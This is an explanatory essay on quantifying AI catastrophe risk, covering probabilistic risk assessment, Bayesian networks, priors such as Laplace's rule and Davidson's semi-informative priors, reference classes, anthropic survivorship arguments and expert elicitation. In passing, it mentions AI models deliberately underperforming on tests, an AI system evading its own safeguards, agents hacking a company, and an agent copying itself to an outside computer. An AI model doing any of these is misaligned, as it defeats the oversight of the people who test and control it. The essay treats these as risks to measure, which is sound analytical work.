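Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two risk consultants to the nuclear industry, gave probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) its standard definition of risk in 1981. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a triplet of a possible scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A full assessment is a list of such triplets.

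Kaplan and Garrick then distinguished two meanings of "likelihood". One is how often the scenario would occur if the plant could run for a very long time. This frequency is unknown. The other is how strongly the analyst believes in each possible value of that frequency, which she can express as a probability distribution.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a new reactor design would have an accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it once in 100 years. Her probability of an accident next year is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 917, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the 10% chance of a flaw.

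If she has two plants of this design, either both have the flaw or neither does. The chance that both have an accident in the same year is therefore 0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01², or about 1 in 100,000. Squaring the single-plant figure of 1 in 917 would give about 1 in 840,000, which is too low because it treats the two accidents as independent. She can't treat them that way while she doesn't know whether the design has the flaw, even if the plants are on different continents and share no equipment.

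George Apostolakis, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended this use of subjective probability in the journal *Science* in 1990. Assessing a rare accident means combining test results, operating records and expert opinion, and he argued that only the Bayesian theory of probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, provides a framework for combining all three. On this view, frequencies are evidence that should change the analyst's beliefs. Even an engineer who takes a valve's failure rate from a handbook makes a subjective judgement when choosing a reference class.

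### What changes with AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. For a power grid, they can draw the generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why engineers can't do the same for a modern AI model. Training on data shapes the model's inner workings, and developers do not design them piece by piece, so nobody can divide the model into parts with separate jobs and known failure rates. A model may also fail in a way nobody has listed, for example by meeting its stated objective through a method its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

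Correlation is also harder to avoid. Jackson and colleagues point out that the abilities of AI models tend to improve together, so a model that is useful for one step of an attack is probably useful for the next. The failures of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 were not independent either. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work because *n* quantities form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

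Attackers, unlike pumps, react to the people who study them. When defenders block one route, attackers look for another, and the defenders have to respond again. This can happen within a single attack or over months. Most AI risk models describe one typical attack on a fixed defence, so they can soon be out of date. An AI system that tried to evade its own safeguards would create the same difficulty without any human attacker.

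### Bands, benchmarks and networks

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the thin evidence by asking for less precision. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features of the system that would make them possible. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. For the likelihood they multiply three probabilities, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give as

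P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. Expressing the probabilities as bands makes it harder to mistake a rough guess for a measurement, but the range widens quickly when assessors multiply the bands. If the first probability is between 10% and 100% and the other two are each between 1% and 10%, the product could be from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

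Murray and colleagues want results exact enough to compare with a limit, such as the probability that a certain kind of cyberattack will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They first estimate these quantities for attacks without AI, using past incidents where they can, and then estimate how much AI would change each one.

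The evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI model could reliably solve. The estimates give a rough curve relating benchmark performance to probability. When a developer releases a new model, an assessor can test it on the benchmark and read the probability off the curve.

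Each expert gives a best guess and a range. Murray and colleagues turn these into a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. The Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, for example, peaks at 12.5% and puts 90% of the probability between about 4% and 43%. A computer then draws a random value for each step from its curve, combines the values into a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals in this *Monte Carlo simulation* shows how uncertain the final estimate is. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so one expert's pessimism about every step carries through to the total.

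Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is a good sign, but he was only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, where experts have experience to draw on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) relied on nine human experts and on AI models that simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI itself.

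The method leaves out some links between its quantities. For example, it does not connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. It also leaves out a link between estimates that rely on the same test scores. AI models may score below their true ability, either because testers fail to draw out their full ability or because the models deliberately underperform. Every estimate based on those scores would then be too low, just as all four safeguards fail together when the AI system is more capable than it appeared in tests. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would influence the results more than any other quantity if they included it in their models.

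A *Bayesian network* is one way to include such common causes. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. In a small network for the four safeguards, one node stands for whether the system is more capable than its tests showed, and an arrow runs from it to each safeguard. For each node, someone has to supply the probability of every possible state, given each combination of states of the nodes that influence it. A computer can then work from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects. If the monitoring fails, the probability that the system is unexpectedly capable rises from 10% to 70%. If the access limits then fail too, it rises to 98%, which is why the last two safeguards in the table have about a 70% chance of failing.

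*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when the cyber risk from AI has become intolerable. The networks would combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. One way to do this is to treat an expert's opinion as a set of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of attacks of some kind succeed, and analysts give her opinion the weight of ten cases, two of them successes. If 3 of 30 real attacks then succeed, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 30), or 12.5%. Analysts have already used Bayesian networks for accidents with few records, such as ship collisions and chemical plant failures that spread from one unit to the next.

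In a Bayesian network, a node that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those causes. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues also accept that there may be too little data to support a complex network.

The three approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use a simple Bayesian network to combine their steps. They differ mainly in how much evidence they need. Exact estimates make most sense for cyberattacks, where past incidents provide a starting point. Loss of control has no such starting point, so broad bands are easier to defend, even if they are too wide to settle many decisions.

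### Coverage and validation

Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their example. This was far more than they could model in detail, so they picked a small set, favouring the kinds of attack that have been common in the past. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop on AI risk modelling where 22 experts discussed the problem of leaving scenarios out. The experts warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help people choose between safeguards, but they need an upper bound to show that a system is safe. Even the lower bound is reliable only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high.

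Adding detail does not necessarily make an estimate more reliable. Experts may find a small step easier to judge than a whole attack, but splitting a risk into steps can change their answers. Some participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models. A model with dozens of poorly supported inputs can look more exact than a rough estimate but be less reliable, because small changes in those inputs may produce large changes in the result.

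Risk models are also hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with later floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still check some parts of a risk model. For example, they can run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI model helps beginners with a task, then compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step.

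Analysts can also build several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the total risk but still rank the same safeguard as the most useful, in which case a decision-maker can act on the ranking. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both depend on the same benchmarks or experts.

### When the calculation is wrong

American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues work out that this is once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers have to calculate the risk, and they may make mistakes.

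Toby Ord and two other researchers, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explained in 2010 what this means for very small probabilities. Suppose someone argues that a disaster X is extremely unlikely. The argument may be sound or flawed, so

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". A risk assessment usually reports only P(X | sound). Suppose this is one in a billion, but one such argument in 1,000 is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. Then

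P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the computed risk. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the analyst refined her calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

Careful experts make serious errors. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million tons, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Ord and his colleagues applied their formula to the arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

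A disaster can be unlikely even when the argument that it won't happen is flawed. If a proof that a bridge will stand contains a mistake, the bridge will probably still stand. The analyst has to estimate P(X | flawed) from what she knows apart from her original calculation. A second safety argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first's. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then 1 in a million. But the second argument adds very little if both depend on the same mistaken assumption.

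The possibility of model error matters much less for a large risk estimate than for an estimate of one in a billion, and it can lower the large estimate. Suppose a researcher's model gives a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 2%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

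Kaplan and Garrick answered the objection that no list of accident scenarios is ever complete by adding an item for all the scenarios that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call an item like this the *catch-all*. It makes the list complete by definition, but someone still has to give it a probability.

In a Bayesian network, the catch-all can be a "leak", the chance that the outcome happens through a route not in the network. If two independent routes have a 10% and a 5% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 14.5%. An independent leak of 5% raises this to 18.8%. Murray and colleagues agree that the leak is important and that they have not included every route, but they set the leak to zero to keep their first models simple.

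Unknown routes to a disaster matter most when the known ones are unlikely. If the known routes have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 and the unknown ones 1 in 1,000, the analyst has modelled only about a tenth of the risk.

No model can supply the probability of the catch-all, the causes nobody has listed, because a model calculates risk only from causes that someone has described. Running the simulation a million more times makes the estimate for those causes more precise but gives no information about the others. In an industry with a long accident record, analysts can use past accidents to estimate how much the model leaves out. If 3 of the last 10 accidents happened in ways that earlier assessments had missed, the listed scenarios probably account for about 70% of the risk, so a computed risk of 1 in 10,000 should be raised to about 1 in 7,000.

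Assessors have no past AI catastrophes to compare with the lists. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has foreseen, but assessors have to choose its size by judgement. A long period without a catastrophe is some reason to shrink the buffer. It is a weaker reason if the technology keeps changing, because safe experience with today's AI models is poor evidence about failures that only a much more capable model could cause.

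## How a first estimate is chosen without a frequency

Anyone who estimates the probability of an event that has never happened has to start from some number, called a prior. Mathematicians and forecasters have proposed several rules for choosing it. Depending on the rule and how it is applied, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 can be less than one in a thousand or more than one half.

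### Equal shares

The oldest rule, the *principle of indifference*, gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one of them. It works well for a die because the six faces are physically alike and everybody agrees that there are six.

Nobody has an agreed list of possibilities for AI. A person who knows nothing about the subject might list two, that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 or that it doesn't, and give each a probability of 1/2. Somebody equally ignorant might list three: people never build very powerful AI, they build it and stay in control, or they build it and a catastrophe follows. Catastrophe then gets 1/3. If a third person splits catastrophe into war, a pandemic and a takeover by machines, and sets these beside a single safe outcome, the total for catastrophe is 3/4. The principle offers no way to choose between the lists. (People's own estimates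 also shift when a questionnaire divides the options differently.)

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the same trouble arises in pure geometry. If we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and then a straight line across the circle at random, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. If we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3. If we pick a random distance from the centre and draw the line at that distance, it is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, it is 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and all three fit the description "at random".

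Risk analysts meet Bertrand's problem whenever they don't know the size of a risk. Suppose an analyst knows only that the yearly chance of some disaster is between one in a million and one in ten. If she treats all values in that range as equally likely, her estimate for next year is the midpoint, about 5%. With the same information, she could instead treat every factor of ten as equally likely, so that "between one in a million and one in 100,000" is as likely as "between one in 100 and one in ten". Her estimate would then be about 0.9%.

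People who know little about a risk can also give it a high estimate without using any formal rule. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a huge eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything, and answers 5%. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The friend meant to be humble, but he had no grounds for thinking that an event he knew little about must have at least a 5% chance of happening.

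### Laplace's rule of succession

The principle of indifference does not account for the fact that the event has not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to include this. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

His method assumes that an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each year, and that nobody knows *p*. Before looking at the record, he treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. If *p* were known, the chance of *n* years without the event would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives

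∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* years without the event is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that *m* more quiet years will follow *n* quiet ones, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is therefore

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After nine years without the event, for example, the chance of it happening in the tenth is 1/11, as if the record contained two more years, one with the event and one without.

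There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100. If we start the record in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research, there have been 70 years without an AI catastrophe. The chance of one by 2100 is then 74/145, or 51%. If we start it 200,000 years ago, when our species was already alive, the chance of extinction by 2100 is 74/200,075, or about 0.04%. Changing the start date changes the answer by a factor of nearly 1,400.

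The long record suits asteroids and supervolcanoes, which threatened people in the Stone Age as much as they do now, but not AI, which did not exist then. The same reasoning also excludes most of the years since 1956, because computers were too limited to cause a catastrophe. If no year so far counts as a real test, *n* is 0 and the formula gives 74/75, or about 99%. This figure isn't credible, because it comes from Laplace's starting assumption that the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first year.

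Tom Davidson made this criticism in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study of a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. Davidson points out that someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters much less once the record is long. Counting in months since 1956 changes the 51% for 2100 by less than half a percentage point.

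The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed another prior in 1946, partly to deal with Bertrand's problem. He wanted a rule that gave the same conclusions whether an analyst described a risk by its probability, its odds or some other scale. For an event that either happens or doesn't, his rule puts more weight than Laplace's on values of *p* close to 0 and 1. This suits the idea that many things are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

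Jeffreys's prior in effect adds half a year with the event and half a year without it to the record, so the record outweighs it sooner than it outweighs Laplace's prior. After 70 quiet years, the chance of an event in the next year is 1 in 142, compared with 1 in 72 under Laplace's rule. The chance of an event by 2100 is 30% instead of 51%, or 0.02% instead of 0.04% with the record of 200,000 years. But like Laplace's rule, Jeffreys's prior gives a 50% chance of an event in the first year, and it doesn't help choose when the record should start.

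### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting estimate of 50%. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He wanted a prior that included such common knowledge without relying on a detailed theory of how AI would develop. He published the work with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

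An analyst using his method has four choices to make. She decides what counts as a trial, such as a year of research, and when the trials began. She then sets the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first trial. Finally, she decides how quickly failures should lower that chance. Davidson expresses this last choice as a number of "virtual successes", like the extra year with the event in Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, there are *v* virtual successes and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success in the next trial is

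1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of research have failed. With one virtual success, the estimated chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which would make sense only for someone who was very sure of the difficulty from the start. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/600. Davidson thinks this is far too much, since 50 years of failure should not surprise anyone when the chance of success is 1 in 100 each year. He prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

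With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The three priors give the following chances of an event by 2100, for an event that has not happened yet:

| Prior | Chance in the first year | Record starts 70 years ago | Record starts 200,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 51% | 0.04% |
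| Jeffreys | 50% | 30% | 0.02% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 0.3% | 17% | 0.04% |

A long record leaves little room for the first-trial probability to matter. With a short record it matters a great deal, and Davidson found that it affected his results more than any of his other choices. He looked for evidence about it in four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability for AGI | Davidson's view of the evidence |
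|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Well-known unsolved problems in mathematics | About 1/170 | Least informative |

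For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successful projects, which had taken a median of 75 years. He lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. He used the technologies of 2020 to check for excessive optimism. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, which doesn't happen. The mathematical problems had the best data but the least in common with AGI. Davidson considered all four arguments weak and combined them by judgement. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

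With each year from 1956 counted as a trial, this gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. The figure was low mostly because the first estimate was low, as 64 years of failure only reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. To get a much lower figure, someone would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

The start date also mattered less than it does under Laplace's rule. If the trials began in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to 0.2%. Davidson argued that this gives ancient years too much weight, because technology advanced slowly then. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the chance was 3%. This is a sensible way to treat a long record for any risk that depends on technology,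 although someone still has to choose the weights.

He also defined trials by effort instead of time. One version counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. Another counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Because both were growing fast, there would be many trials by 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. He then averaged the three versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and gave less weight to versions that had made AGI by 2020 more likely. This gave an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less central but still plausible choices gave between 1% and 18% for 2036, and between 5% and 35% for 2100.

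A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's method, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Nobody has in fact tried to build AGI once a year and failed, but Davidson uses the trials only as a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI will take. He compared his method with models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two. This addresses the objection to trials but does little to justify his first-trial probability of 1/300, which still rests on his reading of four weak analogies.

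### Davidson's figures in 2026

Some of Davidson's assumptions are already out of date. His compute estimates assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost either $100 million or $100 billion, with slightly more weight on the lower figure. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so companies passed the lower figure about 13 years before 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and Davidson's preferred view of how computing power compares with research effort, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 7% at the lower level of spending to 13% at the higher.

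In the version that counts calendar years, by contrast, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6% if nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, mainly because only ten years are left. Few people who follow AI would now accept such a low figure. In 2023 Davidson published a separate, more detailed model with a median date of 2043 for AGI, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* comments that even 2043 "now feels on the late side". According to a passage from that essay quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Davidson's 2023 forecast of spending on computing power was about right, but algorithms improved by around 200% a year, much faster than he had assumed.

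None of this refutes the 2021 estimate as a prior, because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close researchers were to AGI and how fast they were approaching it. In 2021 he thought this omission made his figures for the next few years too high, since the best AI systems were still so limited. By 2026 it makes them look too low. A prior of this kind is a starting point, and anyone who used it unchanged in 2026 would be ignoring most of what has happened in the field since 2021.

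AGI could also arrive without any catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from AGI is therefore Davidson's probability that AGI is built multiplied by the chance that it then leads to catastrophe, which his reference classes can't be used to estimate. If that chance is 10%, his 20% probability of AGI by 2100 becomes a 2% risk of catastrophe.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Other people have looked for reference classes that bear on the catastrophe itself. The classes give very different numbers.

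One first estimate of the risk of human extinction comes from the rate at which species die out. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a natural background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or about 0.015% over the 74 years to 2100. But 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. Relative to the 29,400 species that the study assessed, that is about 1.1% per 74 years, some 75 times the background rate. People who worry about AI tend to prefer the recent rate, because humans caused much of it and they fear that AI could be to humans what humans have been to other animals. However, many of the lost species had small populations confined to a few places, unlike the eight billion humans spread across every continent.

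Past deadly attacks and accidents give a far smaller estimate. titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which followed a regular pattern, with deadlier attacks being rarer. Extending that trend to the death of the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data span three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the extension spans another seven. If the trend curved downwards even slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller. A similar study of deaths caused by AI would have too few cases to show any trend.

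The industrial revolution is a precedent for how much AI might change society. Davidson uses this kind of comparison to limit the chance that AGI arrives in the first year to 1/130, assuming that two developments of such importance have occurred in history. However, this limit applies only to AGI's arrival, and an industrial revolution is not a catastrophe in the relevant sense.

If the reference class is all new technologies, the estimate for AI depends on how finely one counts them, such as whether a new walnut cracker is a separate technology. By Laplace's rule, 1,000 past technologies that didn't end the world would give the next one about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it, and a million would give it about a one in a million chance.

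Doomsday predictions have the same difficulty. A hundred failed predictions would give the next one about a 1% chance of coming true, but it isn't obvious what to count. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October. This could count as one failed prediction or two. It is also doubtful whether a prediction based on the Book of Daniel belongs in the same class as a warning from engineers about a machine they are building.

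### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which of many possible classes to assign an event to the *reference-class problem*. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice for car insurance, where even a narrow class contains thousands of cases. For AI, the narrowest class is "catastrophes caused by machines more capable than people", which contains no cases.

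The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that induction from past cases cannot give a usable probability of human extinction from AI. They accept that the problem is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, but they are still good enough to run a business. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever done so, but an exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks such classes are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that they can be for politics, but think human extinction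 from AI is much further from any precedent. They think species extinctions, industrial revolutions and fatal accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Davidson answers this kind of doubt by using several imperfect reference classes at once. An analyst lists the classes that seem relevant, works out what probability each one suggests, and weights them by how closely they resemble the event. Each argument may be weak, but together they can rule out some values. This seems reasonable for the arrival of AGI. Scientists have spent decades trying to build ambitious technologies, including AGI, and the record makes both "certainly within ten years" and "certainly never" hard to defend as starting points. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far if they mean that such a record is no evidence at all about whether people will build very powerful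 AI.

Weighting works less well for loss of control. Suppose an analyst gives 40% of the weight to the background rate of extinction, 40% to titotal's extension of terrorist attacks, and 20% to vertebrate extinctions since 1900. Her average is about 0.23%, and 97% of it comes from the recent extinctions. Making titotal's figure a thousand times smaller would barely change the average, but doubling the weight on recent extinctions would nearly double it. So her estimate depends almost entirely on how closely she thinks humans facing advanced AI would resemble animals facing humans. That is the question people disagree about, though the calculation at least shows critics which assumption to challenge.

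### Surviving to look back

All these methods treat a past without the event as evidence that the event is rare. Some researchers object that this evidence is weak for extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a past in which it had happened.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that the Earth's survival for more than four billion years may not show that disasters that would destroy it are rare. If intelligent life needs that long to evolve, all observers will be on planets that have lasted that long, even if disasters sterilise a typical planet every thousand years and nearly all planets are dead. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead. If cosmic disasters often destroyed whole regions of space, few planets would have had the chance to form late, and most observers would live on planets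 that formed early. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. This limit applies only to disasters from outside, not to those a civilisation causes itself.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures the possible distortion with a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and *Q* the chance that humans would survive it. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share with a catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). The true chance *P* is larger than this share by a factor of

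(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, survivors find a catastrophe in their past 9% of the time, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency they observe. If *Q* is 90%, the factor is 1.06. The objection therefore matters most for events that would kill everyone, and hardly at all for a nuclear war that would very probably leave survivors.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that could kill everyone, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They wrote that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to kill everyone.

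The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake because it leaves out half of the evidence. To illustrate, suppose that 100 calm worlds each have a 20% chance of a disaster and 100 violent worlds each have an 80% chance. In both kinds of world, half of all disasters kill everyone.

| History | Calm worlds | Violent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 80 | 20 |
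| Disaster, with survivors | 10 | 40 |
| Disaster, no survivors | 10 | 40 |

A person alive in one of these worlds sees no disaster in its past. The table contains 80 calm worlds and 20 violent ones that match this description, so the odds are 4 to 1 that hers is calm. The odds would be the same if disasters never killed anyone.

Those who believe in the distortion look only at worlds with survivors. Among these, 20 out of 60 violent worlds have a clean record, compared with 20 out of 100 when all violent worlds are counted. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of calm, supporting it by only about 2.7 to 1. But survival also supports calm, by 1.5 to 1, because people survive in 90 calm worlds and only 60 violent ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4 to 1 again. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel in the same way for the asteroid and supervolcano records, and that the observed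 rate is therefore a fair guide to the true one.

The disagreement is about whether someone may count her own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whom fifty expert marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Thomas relies on the same principle, that what a person should believe depends on the evidence she has, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether she could have had different evidence. This seems right, although anyone who thinks that probabilities should take our existence as given from the start will not accept it.

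Humanity's long survival puts tight limits on the chance of extinction from natural risks, if that survival counts as evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. They conclude that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests it is probably below 1 in 870,000. They think survivorship bias is unlikely to change these limits much, and the limits also fit the rate at which other mammals have died out.

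The limits do not apply to AI, even if Thomas is right. People who think advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and people who think it will be harmless would both have expected humanity to survive the AI systems of 1956 to 2026, so those 70 years give almost no reason to favour either view.

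## How probabilities are elicited from experts and combined

Seventy years without an AI catastrophe cannot show whether much more advanced AI will be safe, so most published estimates of the risk come from asking experts. Casual questions get poor answers because, as the statements of September 2026 showed, two experts may mean different events or dates, and it is often unclear what evidence either is using. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of asking that nuclear engineers, volcanologists and food-safety agencies have used for decades.

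### From question to estimate

Suppose a regulator wants to know how long an AI company would take to notice that one of its agents had copied itself to an outside computer. There are too few cases for a useful average, so the regulator hires a facilitator and a dozen experts.

The facilitator starts by defining the question. She has to settle which companies count, when the time period starts, and whether an automatic alert that nobody reads counts as noticing. Decision analysts test a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but never interprets a question. The definition isn't ready if the clairvoyant would have to ask what the words mean, as with "Will people lose control of AI?"

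The facilitator then briefs the experts. They all read the same evidence and practise on questions with known answers, which shows them how often the true value falls outside their ranges.

Each expert then works alone and gives three numbers, called *quantiles*. An expert who answers 2 hours, 12 hours and 10 days thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would notice within 2 hours, a 50% chance within 12 hours and a 95% chance within 10 days. The gap between the outer numbers shows how unsure she is. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether humans will go extinct by 2100, she gives a single probability.

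The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss them. Two experts may differ widely simply because, for example, one assumes that companies record all outgoing traffic and the other assumes that they don't. The experts then answer again in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. Finally, the facilitator combines the answers.

### Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke

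The main protocols differ in how the experts talk to one another and in how the facilitator arrives at a single result.

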